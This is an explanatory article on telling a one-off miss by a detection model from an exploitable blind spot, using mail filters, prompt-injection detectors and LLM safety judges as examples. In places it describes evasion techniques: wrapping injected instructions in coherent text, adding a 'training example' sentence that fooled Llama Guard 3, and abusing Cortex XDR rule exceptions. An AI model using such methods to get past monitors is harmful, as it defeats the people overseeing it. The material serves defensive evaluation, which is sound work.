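# How to tell a one-off miss by an AI detection model from a blind spot an attacker can use on demand

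## What a missed attack can mean, and why the average miss rate hides it

A detection model is a trained program that scores an input and flags it as malicious when the score passes a threshold. Organisations run these models on email, files, network traffic, face and voice checks, and the text people send to chatbots. All of them let some attacks through. A malicious input that the model does not flag is a miss, or false negative. The miss rate is the share of malicious inputs, overall or of one kind, that the model misses.

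A security team often first learns of the problem from a single reported miss. It may be a one-off miss, which doesn't point to any wider kind of input on which the model fails. Or it may belong to a blind spot, a recognisable kind of malicious input that the model misses far more often than the rest. A blind spot is exploitable if an attacker can produce its defining feature without more effort or expense than the attack is worth. An exploitable blind spot needs urgent repair and a one-off miss needs little more than a log entry, but the team can't tell which it has from one missed input alone.

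### From score to verdict

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write the decision rule for models that audit the actions of AI agents. It fits a spam filter equally well. In slightly simpler notation:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) \ge \theta\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score of input $x$, $\theta$ is the threshold, and the verdict is 1 (flag) if the score reaches the threshold and 0 (let through) if it does not. Training determines $f$, but people choose the threshold separately and in different ways. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text so that a language model will follow them. He set each threshold so that only 1% of a set of harmless prompts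 scored above it. Some products let the customer choose. Microsoft, for example, lists customisable phishing thresholds among the settings of its Defender mail protection.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, and each further cut in missed attacks adds more false alarms than the last. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) illustrates this with made-up figures in which cutting one error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it again to 0.1% might raise the other to 2%. It also gives the real example of Gmail, which at the time let 0.1% of spam into the inbox to keep wrongly filtered mail down to 0.05%, because users will put up with deleting occasional spam but not with losing a legitimate email.

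When attacks are rare, a low threshold produces more false alerts for each attack caught than these percentages suggest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions contain an attack, and a model catches 16 of them while wrongly flagging a fifth of the 980 harmless sessions. That makes 196 false alerts, about twelve for each true one. Abbasi and colleagues measured almost exactly this ratio (12.2 to one, at a 2% attack rate) for a detector that scores respectably on the usual summary measure. So a team can't respond to every miss by lowering the threshold far enough to catch it.

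A threshold set on one kind of traffic can also be wrong for another. Biswas used a general-purpose language model as a detector, set its threshold on ordinary prompts, and kept that threshold when testing it on instructions hidden in documents to hijack a model's output. The scores still separated attacks from harmless documents well, with a randomly chosen attack outscoring a randomly chosen harmless document about 91% of the time. But the detector missed 80.5% of the attacks because nearly all the scores had shifted below the threshold.

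You also can't tell much about the kind of miss from the missed input's score. A score just under the threshold doesn't reliably indicate bad luck, or a score near zero something worse. In Biswas's main comparison of three released detectors, the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, which he interprets as near-certainty. But the detectors' thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so anything they missed had to score close to zero.

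Some misses are unavoidable at any threshold that leaves the service usable, because the model cannot distinguish some attacks from legitimate traffic. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit of this kind for filters that guard language models. For a suitably constructed model, harmful prompts can be written so that any filter significantly faster than the model is unable to distinguish them from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve without a minimum amount of computing time. It shows that such cases exist but doesn't give a miss rate for any filter in use. Still, a team that treats every miss as proof of a defect will try to fix some that no filter of that speed could have caught.

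### Four questions inside "reproducible"

Take an invented company whose mail filter has let through one fake invoice. An engineer sends the mail through the filter again, it passes again, and the ticket now says "reproducible". That word could be the answer to any of four questions:

1. Does the same input escape again?
2. Do close variants of it escape?
3. Does the same feature hide other attacks?
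4. Can an attacker produce that feature with the access they have?

A "yes" to one of these questions does not settle the next, and the engineer has so far answered only whether the same input escapes again. For most models, the answer is almost always yes. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained model that no longer learns is deterministic, so it always gives an identical input the same response, right or wrong. By that description, even a one-off miss will repeat when the same input is submitted again. Deployed systems can vary slightly, which is a reason to score the input more than once.

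If the model also misses the invoice when the amount and supplier's name are changed, the failure covers more than one exact string of characters. It might still be limited to this invoice template.

One miss may not show whether the same feature of the mail would hide *other* attacks, as one of Biswas's experiments illustrates. He surrounded harmless-sounding hijacking instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent, ordinary text or meaningless padding. With the full 600 characters, the instructions scored 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding on the detector ProtectAI-v2, whose threshold was 0.028. On Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from another vendor, they scored near zero whatever surrounded them. A team that had only seen such an instruction get past both detectors inside a business document couldn't have told that the two misses had different causes. Coherent text hides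 the attack from ProtectAI-v2, but Prompt-Guard-2 doesn't react to the instruction in any surroundings, so an attacker gains nothing there by wrapping it in a document.

Blind spots also differ in how easily an attacker can reach them. The agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues studied use features such as the length of the text that a tool returns to the agent. An attacker who plants text in that output can set its length directly. Other features depend on what the hijacked agent does next, such as the share of its actions that change data, and the attacker can only influence those. A blind spot tied to length would therefore be much easier to reach than one tied to the agent's later behaviour, even if the two had identical miss rates. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, describes a blind spot that was easy to reach. Researchers reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus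 model and found that it strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files. Appending those characters to a malicious file, which any malware writer can do, was enough to get it past the model.

### What the average leaves out

Divide the malicious inputs into kinds. Let $w_k$ be the share of them that belongs to kind $k$, and $m_k$ the miss rate within that kind. The overall miss rate is then the weighted sum

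$$M = \sum_k w_k\, m_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The $m_k$ belong to the model and its threshold. The $w_k$ depend on what attackers happened to send, or on what a tester happened to collect. An attacker who can choose the kind is not bound by last month's weights. They can put all the weight on the kind with the highest miss rate, and since a weighted average never exceeds its largest member, what they face is

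$$\max_k m_k \;\ge\; M.$$

At the invented company, the filter receives 10,000 phishing emails in a month and misses 200. Some of the 10,000 have a long quoted business conversation below the message, like a reply thread between colleagues.

| Phishing mails (invented figures) | Received | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a long quoted business conversation | 200 | 53 | 26.5% |
| Without one | 9,800 | 147 | 1.5% |
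| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

The sum is 0.02 × 26.5% + 0.98 × 1.5% = 2.0%. Mails with a conversation contribute about half a percentage point to it. If the company repaired the weakness completely, so that the filter missed these mails no more often than the others, the monthly figure would fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which a manager could easily put down to a quiet month. An attacker who always adds such a conversation faces 26.5%, more than thirteen times the average. (This takes for granted that the conversation is what lowers the score. If phishers who quote conversations simply write better mails, a clumsy one would gain less by copying them.)

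The team knows none of this. It has one fake invoice that contains a quoted conversation, but the invoice also has an attachment, a sender, a layout and a style of wording, and any of these could explain the miss. The team doesn't know about the 200 either, because nobody counts a miss until somebody notices it.

The highest miss rate for any kind of input depends on how finely the kinds are divided. If every input is its own kind, a deterministic model's miss rate for each kind is either 0% or 100%. The highest is then 100% for any model that has ever missed anything, which is true but useless. A kind has to be recognisable and contain enough inputs for its miss rate to be informative, so searching for groups of similar misses takes some statistical care.

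The other is to confuse a kind's miss rate with its share of the misses. The two usually differ, and in the invented case both are 26.5% only because there are 200 conversation mails and 200 misses. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that semantic attacks made up 845 of 1,355 misses (62%) in one configuration of a defence and 129 of 182 (71%) in another. Their share rose even though total misses fell by almost nine tenths. This is good evidence that misses cluster, but it does not by itself show a blind spot, because a category can dominate the misses simply by being common.

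Biswas's results do give rates by kind, with one frozen threshold for each detector:

| Kind of attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, which coax a model out of its rules | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Injected instructions in a standalone prompt | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in a document | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
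| Output-hijacking instructions planted in a document | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 misses 30% of all 869 of his attacks. Without the jailbreak prompts, which make up nearly half of the collection, it misses 54% at the same threshold. Both figures are correct, but they are averages over different mixtures of attacks, and an attacker who can choose freely would use neither mixture.

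### Random and systematic failure

Engineers already have a distinction that seems to fit this problem. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions from the 2010 edition. A random hardware failure occurs "at a random time" and results from degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can eliminate it. The *systematic failure* entry (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, has the same wording. A third edition of the standard is close, as voting on its first part ended on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

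Under the standard's definitions, a one-off miss by a fixed model is as systematic as a blind spot. A note in the standard counts every failure of a safety-related system as systematic unless it is a random hardware failure, and software does not wear out. Given the same input, the model will miss again. According to another note, one can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause. Safety engineers use this technique in the laboratory, and an attacker can use it to cause a miss deliberately.

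Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, think the words "systematic" and "random" are misleading. "Systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure. Even when that mechanism is deterministic, the failures look random over time to the system's owner, who cannot predict which inputs will arrive. Pai builds on the same idea for a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs at airports. He defines the model's failure probability as the combined frequency of all the inputs it gets wrong. Given that the system looks at twelve images and needs six detections, he then derives a requirement that the model miss a sign in at most one image in ten. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects this kind of reasoning for machine learning, arguing that failure rates borrowed from hardware do nothing to uncover the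 design faults behind systematic failures.

Pai's approach seems defensible for airport signs. He uses the rate to set a requirement, not to prove that the model meets it, and he warns that the rate holds only while the mix of inputs stays stable. Nobody keeps altering the signs to evade the camera, but the mix doesn't stay stable when attackers choose the inputs. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) had already identified this problem in trying to apply reliability theory to security. Attackers learn about the system, abandon lines of attack that fail and invent ones its owner never imagined, so the fixed mix of inputs that reliability engineers rely on never exists. IEC 61508 mostly leaves malicious action to other standards and sets no requirements of its own for it beyond the analysis of hazards and risks.

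The failures also start to come in clusters. Littlewood and colleagues expected this of breaches because, after the first one, some weaknesses allow many more with little effort. Littlewood and Strigini add that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until somebody closes it. If phishers moved a fifth of next month's mail to the quoted-conversation format, the invented filter's miss rate would rise from 2% to 6.5% without any change to the model.

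## Confirm the miss and rule out faults outside the model

When the engineer at the invented company sent the fake invoice through the mail filter again, the test covered the whole filter, not just the detection model inside it. A mail can reach an inbox without being scored by the model, or because another component let it through after the model flagged it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how these systems are usually arranged, with some components collecting and preparing the input, the model scoring it, and others turning the score into an action. In network intrusion detection, for example, traffic that matches a known signature typically takes a separate path that has no model. So the team first has to establish that the invoice was malicious, and that the model received all of it and scored it below the threshold in force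 at the time.

### What to save before anything changes

The evidence for this disappears quickly, partly because security products keep changing. Palo Alto Networks' *2026.02.11* (2026), the notes for one update to the detection content of its Cortex security products, lists new logic for 70 detectors and 37 detector variations, as well as six new detectors and two removals. The update came out on 23 February 2026. If an attack got through on the 22nd and a team investigated it on the 24th, the team might have been testing different logic without knowing it.

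The table below lists what to save. An attack must pass several checks, called layers, and the detection model is only one of them. An allow-list names senders, files or programs that skip some or all of the checks.

| Save | What later tests use it for |
|---|---|
| The raw input, byte for byte | Checking its label, scoring it again, and making variants that differ in one feature |
| The text and features that the system extracted from it | Finding data lost on the way to the model, and later the feature responsible for the miss |
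| The score, unrounded | Measuring how far each variant moves it |
| The threshold in force | Telling a model miss from a changed setting |
| Versions of the model, rules and configuration, with all allow-lists | Rebuilding the system as it was, and comparing it with retrained models |
| The time of scoring | Matching the miss to updates and outages, and searching the same period for similar misses |
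| The verdict and action of every other layer | Judging whether an attacker would gain anything from the miss |

The raw input is the easiest of these to get wrong. When an employee forwards the fake invoice to the security team, this creates a new mail with a different sender, different technical headers and perhaps an extra level of quoting, so the model's score for it may differ from its score for the attacker's mail. The team needs the original from the mail server and a saved copy of any page it links to, since phishing pages tend to disappear quickly.

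The team needs each score at full precision. One of the prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested had a threshold of 0.004, so a log rounded to two decimal places would show 0.00 for both a miss at 0.003 and a detection at 0.004. Some commercial products show the customer only a verdict, so the team has to ask the vendor for the score, giving the message's identifier and time, before the vendor's logs expire. The team should also ask which score the product acted on, because a product may calculate several. Proofpoint, a mail-security vendor, has disputed outside research on this point.

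### Faults that look like model misses

The label comes first, because the later tests mean little if the input was harmless. Label errors are rare among all inputs, but they pile up among the apparent misses. If somebody wrongly labels an ordinary mail as phishing, the model will usually let it through, correctly, and the mail will then count as a miss. Let $e$ be the share of inputs labelled malicious that are in fact harmless, $a$ the rate at which the model flags harmless inputs, and $m$ its true miss rate. The share of apparent misses that are really label errors is

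$$\frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a) + (1-e)\,m}.$$

If 1% of the mails labelled as attacks are actually harmless, the model misses 2% of real attacks, and its false-alarm rate is close to zero (all invented figures), about a third of the apparent misses are label errors. If the model improves until it misses only 0.5% of attacks, the share rises to two thirds. The formula holds only if the mislabelled mails look no more suspicious than other harmless ones. Employees mostly report mails that look odd, and the model probably flags more of those, so the real share would be somewhat lower. For the invoice, the company can check the label by phoning the supplier on a number it already had. In general, a second person should label the input from evidence outside the model, without knowing the score or the first label.

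Once the team has saved the record, it can quickly check whether the threshold or version changed. If the saved score is below that day's threshold but above the previous one, the new threshold let the mail through, and the model may have behaved exactly as before. If the same bytes now get a clearly different score, somebody has changed the model or the steps that prepare its input. The miss still counts even if the current version detects the mail, because the update may have caught it by accident and the next update may miss it again.

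The model may also have received only part of the input. Many models accept only a limited length of text, and a scanner may not be able to open an attachment that needs a password. In the invented case, missing input is a serious rival explanation. If the filter put the attachment's text after the mail's text and cut off everything beyond a fixed length, a long quoted conversation would push the whole invoice out of the model's input. The team would see a weakness tied to quoted conversations, though any long text would have the same effect. To check, the team compares the extracted text with the raw mail and looks for the invoice's amount and bank details near the end.

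The preparation step can simply lose data, but an attacker can also exploit it to change the input. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss an attack on image recognition in which resizing a manipulated picture changes its content. The model labels the resized picture correctly, so an investigator who checks only the model's answer to the input it received will find nothing wrong. Somebody also has to compare the prepared input with the original.

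Sometimes the model gives no verdict because it runs out of time, crashes, or returns an answer that the next component can't read. Language models are particularly prone to unreadable answers, and some also refuse to read certain files. The system's designer has to choose whether to hold such an input back or let it through to avoid delaying mail. If it is let through, the failure can look like a miss by the model when the software records "no verdict" under the same word as a low score, usually "clean". Signs of this in the log are a missing score, a score of exactly zero, or a processing time equal to the limit. If the log is ambiguous, the team can feed a deliberately unreadable file to a test copy of the filter and check what it records.

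Finally, an allow-list entry may have exempted the input. The team should search every list for anything that matches the missed input, then score the input on a test copy with the exceptions switched off. Some entries let through much more than others. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Add an IOC or BIOC rule exception*, customers of its Cortex XDR product can exempt a program from chosen rules by its cryptographic fingerprint, its name or location, its vendor, the user running it, or the text of the command that started it. An exception based on a name covers any program given that name, whereas one based on a fingerprint covers only one exact file. The company's instructions for an earlier version allowed only one attribute per exception, which made it harder to narrow a loose condition. Loose entries can also weaken a mail filter. If an administrator allow-lists a supplier's whole domain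 to stop false alarms, an intruder who takes over one mailbox there can send mail that the filter exempts.

These faults can also occur together. Even if an allow-list entry let the invoice in, the model may also have given it a low score, and removing the entry would not fix that weakness.

### The exceptions in Cortex XDR

A fault outside the model may be the easiest weakness to exploit. *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR*, published in March 2026 by InfoGuard Labs, the research group of a security company, describes an example. Cortex XDR watches individual computers for attacks using machine learning, file signatures and rules that describe suspicious behaviour. Palo Alto Networks ships these rules in encrypted form. The researchers decrypted them and found numerous exceptions, including one that let any program escape about half of the behavioural rules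 if its starting command contained a certain piece of ordinary text.

The researchers tried this with a well-known technique for stealing passwords from a computer's memory, which Cortex XDR normally blocks. With the text in place, the technique ran undetected. InfoGuard adds that an attacker's program started this way could do "almost anything" on the computer without triggering the rules. That claim goes further than the published demonstration, which covers one technique, and about half the rules still applied. But the researchers could read the rules and see which ones the exception switched off.

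An exception works every time for the rules it covers, whatever the attack looks like otherwise. The blind spot in the invented mail filter is less reliable for an attacker, because the model still catches most of the mails with a quoted conversation. To use an exception, the attacker only has to match a condition, rather than imitate legitimate behaviour well enough to lower a score. Retraining the model does not remove the exception.

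Only secrecy protected the exception, and that protection was weak. The decryption keys seemed to be the same for all customers and versions, so anyone with a copy of the software and enough skill could have read the rules. InfoGuard reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Palo Alto Networks asked for more than the usual 90 days before publication and had removed the broad exceptions by late February 2026. InfoGuard checked the new rules and confirmed the removal, but found that most individual rules still had exceptions an attacker could abuse.

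### Whether the whole system missed the attack

Other layers can make a model's miss harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers:

1. Automation: did a script or bot perform the action?
2. Access: did the account obtain its permission to post legitimately, or is it fake, hijacked or using a stolen access token?
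3. Activity: does the account behave unlike normal users, for instance in how fast it acts or whom it contacts?
4. Application: is the content itself forbidden?

The model that classifies content, the usual target in research papers, belongs to the last layer. A spammer has to get past all four. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the automation layer stops anyone who tries to find out by sending many test posts in a short time. So a picture that fools the content model in a laboratory may be of little use to a spammer with a thousand fake accounts, though it may be more useful to a real user with one. The paper gives no miss rates for the layers, so we can't tell from it how often the first three would stop spam that the fourth would miss.

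The layers also affect one another, which makes a miss harder to repeat. If the access layer rates an account as suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, the activity layer may allow that account fewer actions. After all four layers have run, a separate component chooses the response, which may be to ban the account, remove the post, show a puzzle to prove that the user is human, or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times. An investigator who resubmits the post from a trusted test account has changed the input to the first three layers. If the post is still online, the investigator can't conclude that the content model missed it, because somebody may have set the response component to wait. The investigator needs the saved verdicts of each layer to tell these cases apart.

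Elastic, a security vendor that publishes its detection rules, had to define this distinction when it began paying outsiders to evade them. Its January 2025 terms asked for step-by-step instructions and logs or other proof that the attack had raised no alerts. Evading one rule while others still fired did not count as a full bypass. An attack that raised only low-severity alerts earned the lowest reward, and one that raised none earned the next tier up. The lower tier makes sense because an analyst may never open low-severity alerts.

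In InfoGuard's experiment with Cortex XDR, the researchers first matched a narrow exception in the rule that had blocked them. That rule stopped firing, but another one fired. The password theft succeeded only when they used the broad exception, which suppressed enough of the rules. By Elastic's standard, only the second attempt was a full bypass, at least for the attack they tried.

But Elastic's terms excluded techniques that rely on exceptions in its rules, which is the kind of hole that InfoGuard found. This is reasonable for a bounty, because the exceptions are public, and the vendor accepted them to avoid false alarms and doesn't want to pay people for reporting them. A customer's security team shouldn't copy the exclusion, because an attacker can read the same rules.

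Elastic's offer for behaviour rules on Windows was a trial that ran until 1 September 2025. Its general terms, published on 25 May 2026, contain no separate criteria for evading detection rules, so the 2025 wording is better used as a model than as a current offer. The newer terms still require steps that can be reproduced on a release Elastic currently maintains, and they pay a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. A team could count its own weaknesses the same way. If the quoted conversation caused all 53 missed mails in the invented case, the filter has one weakness to repair.

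### How this step goes wrong

The most common mistake is to block the sender or the exact file, delete the mail from every inbox and close the ticket without first saving the evidence. The deletion may destroy the only unaltered copy. The block also spoils the next test, because the filter now stops the mail before the model scores it. An engineer who tries it again will report that the problem has gone, even though a variant with one changed byte could still get through. Sending the file to the vendor can have the same effect if the vendor responds with a signature for that one file. The team should still block promptly, since that may prevent a payment the same day, but it should copy the evidence first and keep a test system on which the block doesn't apply.

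A case can also close because the wrong setup hides the fault. InfoGuard Labs' *Abusing Cortex XDR Live Response as C2* includes the timeline of another report to Palo Alto Networks, about a remote-support feature that attackers could misuse. The vendor at first couldn't reproduce the problem because its testers ran the program from a folder where it lacked permission to write its log. Three months later, the vendor replied that updates had fixed the issue. InfoGuard tested again on 23 February 2026, with a recent version and new detection content, and found no fix. When a vendor says an update has solved a problem, somebody should therefore run the saved input again before closing the ticket.

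The opposite mistake is to accept a miss that nobody can reproduce. In August 2025 a researcher publicly claimed to have found a way around Elastic's protection software. Elastic (2025) replied that its engineers could not reproduce the reports. When the researcher supplied crash records, Elastic traced them to a known bug in an older version of its driver, which it had fixed a month before the first report. Elastic also said that the researcher's demonstration program caused a different crash and needed administrator rights to do so. This is the vendor's side of a dispute, and Elastic said it would have a neutral third party review the finding. Even so, the version number in the crash records helped explain the crashes.

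Pressure to close cases quickly is growing. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, and blames language models for making reports almost effortless to write. It now sorts them with AI, whose decisions matched those of human engineers 85% of the time on 764 reports with known outcomes. Given that error rate, a rejected report is worth rechecking if it includes a raw input and a version number.

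At the invented company, the supplier confirms that it never sent the invoice. The extracted text is complete, including the bank details, and no allow-list entry matches. The model returned a score below the threshold, which nobody had changed. Together, these checks show that the model itself missed the invoice.

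## Score the same input again, and test retrained models

The checks show that the model missed the fake invoice, but not how often it would miss it again. A single miss in the log could be a mail that gets past the filter every time or only one time in twenty, so the team has to score each mail many times to tell which. If the team can also retrain the model, it can find out whether the miss depends on chance effects in one training run.

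### Why verdicts change when the input does not

As Pai noted, a fixed model should always give the same input the same score. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, checked this on text classifiers they had trained. Repeated scores matched to the last bit as long as nothing about the server changed.

A detector built on a language model often writes its verdict as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token and picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest token, so many engineers assume the verdict is repeatable.

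The same input often doesn't get the same score, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Servers process requests in batches, and the shape of a batch influences the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide between them, and every later token builds on that choice. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation may be repeatable for any given batch, and that the user sees variation because the same request lands in different batches. An engineer who reruns the test at night on a quiet server may therefore see none of the variation that occurs in working hours.

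Rounding matters mainly when the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. A similar condition holds for any detection model with a threshold. If changes on the server move the score $f(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the verdict can change only when

$$|f(x) - \theta| \le \varepsilon.$$

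Kasa and colleagues found that, at full numerical precision, changing the batch size moved probabilities by less than 0.00001 and changed no label in 226,104 comparisons. In a common 16-bit format, which stores fewer digits, it moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points. They also found a cause unrelated to rounding. Servers pad short texts with filler so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In the classifiers built on the language model GPT-2, the padding shifted the position numbers of the real words, and changing its length altered about one label in five. It altered no labels in the classifiers built on BERT, another language model. Whether a classifier is deterministic therefore depends on its server settings as well as the model.

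A detector that uses a language model may or may not give the same input the same score each time, so the team has to measure its own system. *Instability Floors*, a 2026 study of clinical AI agents, reports that setting four locally run language models to temperature zero eliminated the variation in three of them. The fourth still varied a little, as did a model hosted by an outside company.

### Measuring the own flip rate

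A model's own flip rate is how often its verdict changes when somebody scores the same input again unchanged. For a single input, it follows from the probability $p$ that the model misses the input on any one scoring. Two independent scorings disagree if the first is a miss and the second a catch, or the other way round:

$$\text{flip rate} = 2p(1-p).$$

An email that the model misses 6% of the time and one that it misses 94% of the time both have a flip rate of about 11%, although the second is far more useful to an attacker. The team should therefore record how many times the model misses each input, not just how many times its verdict changes.

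An average over many inputs can also hide which verdicts are unstable. A 5% flip rate could mean that the model is equally likely to give either verdict on one input in ten and never changes its verdict on the rest. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) shows that the usual summary figures can hide this instability in detectors that screen agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for AI agents. Four detectors that use a language model scored seven collections of skills three times each. One of them, AI-Infra-Guard, changed its verdict on 31.9% of the skills in one collection. Yet its F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, averaged 0.891 over the three runs and varied by only about 0.011, so roughly as many verdicts must have become right as became wrong.

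Across all the detectors and collections, the share of skills with inconsistent verdicts ranged from 1.2% to 64.3%. These figures count a skill if any of its three verdicts differed, so they are higher than the flip rates between pairs of scorings. When three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so the worst case corresponds to a pairwise flip rate of about 43%. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking which measure each paper used.

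To measure the rate on its own system, the team scores the missed input and a sample of others repeatedly, with the model version and threshold fixed. The sample should include both harmless inputs and attacks the model usually catches. The team should count changes in each direction separately, because only a change from "flag" to "let through" helps an attacker. It also has to switch off any cache, since a filter that stores the verdict for an email will return that verdict without scoring the email again. Spreading the repeats over busy and quiet hours helps reveal the batch effects.

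Hosted models are harder to keep at a fixed version. *MARS* (2026) used six language models to judge whether programs were malware, but could identify the models only by names that the providers can point to a newer version at any time. One provider also didn't disclose the hardware or numerical format, and two further models dropped out of the main comparison because their provider withdrew them. A verdict that changes between Monday and Friday may therefore reflect a new model, so the team should finish one set of repeats quickly and run another later.

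### When an attack is weaker than the noise

The flip rate is also the baseline for any experiment in which the team alters an input to see whether the model then misses it. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this baseline in its comparison of eight detectors. One was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for questions its user has set in advance and writes no text. Five were general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt-Guard-2, were small models trained for safety filtering and run on the researchers' own machines.

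Every detector received the same attack text under the same decision policy. The four tasks were spotting harmful requests, spotting instructions hidden in a tool's output, choosing an agent's next action, and spotting phishing. The researchers used fifty attack variants and, in most conditions, 100 cases. They measured an attack's success only on malicious inputs that the detector had flagged in their original form, since an attack can't cause a miss that would have happened without it.

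Before attacking anything, they sent 200 harmful and harmless requests and 200 phishing and legitimate emails through the detectors twice more, unchanged.

| Detector | Changed verdicts, harmful requests | Changed verdicts, phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
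| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 0% |

According to the paper's text, the five language-model judges changed 4.0 to 8.6% of their verdicts, but that range doesn't fit the paper's own phishing figures. Li and colleagues conclude from the repeat test that a 5% attack success rate is uninformative for a judge with an 8% flip rate, whereas the same 5% against Jev would be due to the attack.

The argument is right about the danger, and the paper contains an example. When an attacker claimed to be a researcher, 6% of the harmful requests that GPT-6 Astra had flagged got through. That figure should be compared with 7.5%, the share of its verdicts on such requests that the judge changes without any attack. The paper instead compares it with zero, and calls the effect small but real because the 95% interval, 1% to 13%, excludes zero. Another attack got 56% of flagged requests past the same judge, which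 is more than noise could explain.

However, the two rates measure slightly different things. The flip rate includes changes on harmless inputs, changes from "let through" to "flag", and changes between blocking a request and sending it to a human reviewer. The attack success rate includes only malicious inputs that the detector first flagged and then let through. The right baseline for an attack is how often those flagged malicious inputs get through when repeated unchanged, which could be well below 8%. A 5% attack effect might then be real. A team running its own test can avoid this problem by calculating both rates in the same way, on the same inputs.

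Jev's results also show that a score can change between repeats without changing the decision. One of its outputs, a rating of how severe the harm would be, changed on 75% of repeats. The decision changed on only 1%, because the rating seldom crossed the policy's threshold for action.

Llama Guard 3, which is also built on a language model but returns a single label, never changed a phishing verdict when the researchers repeated an email. They then added one sentence to each email saying that it was a training example and not a real attack. Llama Guard 3 had originally caught 52 of the 100 phishing emails, and with the added sentence it missed about 32 of those 52 (62%). Since its flip rate was zero, the sentence must have caused essentially all of these new misses. Such a sentence might also make the victim suspicious, so this doesn't yet show that a real phisher would gain as much, but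 it does show that a repeat test can't measure how easily a change to the input will fool a model. If anything, perfect repeatability helps the attacker, who can find a change that works once and rely on it afterwards.

### Answers that nobody can read

A repeat test needs a rule for what counts as a change, and the choice of rule can matter more than the effect under study. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied language models that judge whether an AI agent has followed a written safety policy. They tested whether rewording the policy without altering its meaning changed the verdicts. They first ran each case three times with the original wording at temperature zero, which gave baseline flip rates between 0.7% and 6.8%. They then subtracted this baseline from the share of verdicts that changed under the new wording.

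Subtracting the baseline can reverse the ranking of two models. Rewording changed about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and about 4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But GPT-5.4-mini had a baseline of 6.8%, so the new wording accounted for only 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Claude Haiku's baseline was 0.7%, so rewording accounted for 3.6 points. Doubling the number of baseline runs to six moved no baseline by more than 0.4 points, so three runs per case were enough to estimate the average, though they would not be enough for a single suspicious email.

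Weng and colleagues' program could not read 153 of Gemini 3 Flash's 735 answers to reworded policies because they were malformed. Rewording changed 7.6% of verdicts beyond the baseline if the researchers left these answers out, and 26.6% if they counted each one as a change. They report both figures, which is sensible when the aim is to describe the model.

The right figure for a security team depends on what its filter does with mail that gets no readable verdict. Unreadable answers count as misses if the filter delivers that mail, but not if it holds it back. An attacker who can make a detector's answers unreadable on purpose has found a weakness in the whole system, even if the model never misjudged an attack.

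### What fifty scorings can show

At the invented company, the team scores the fake invoice fifty more times, and the filter misses it every time. The team also scores another phishing mail that slipped through that week fifty more times, and the filter misses it three times. (All these figures are invented.) The team leaves the original miss out of both counts. It selected these mails because the filter had missed them, so including that miss would bias the estimated miss rate upwards.

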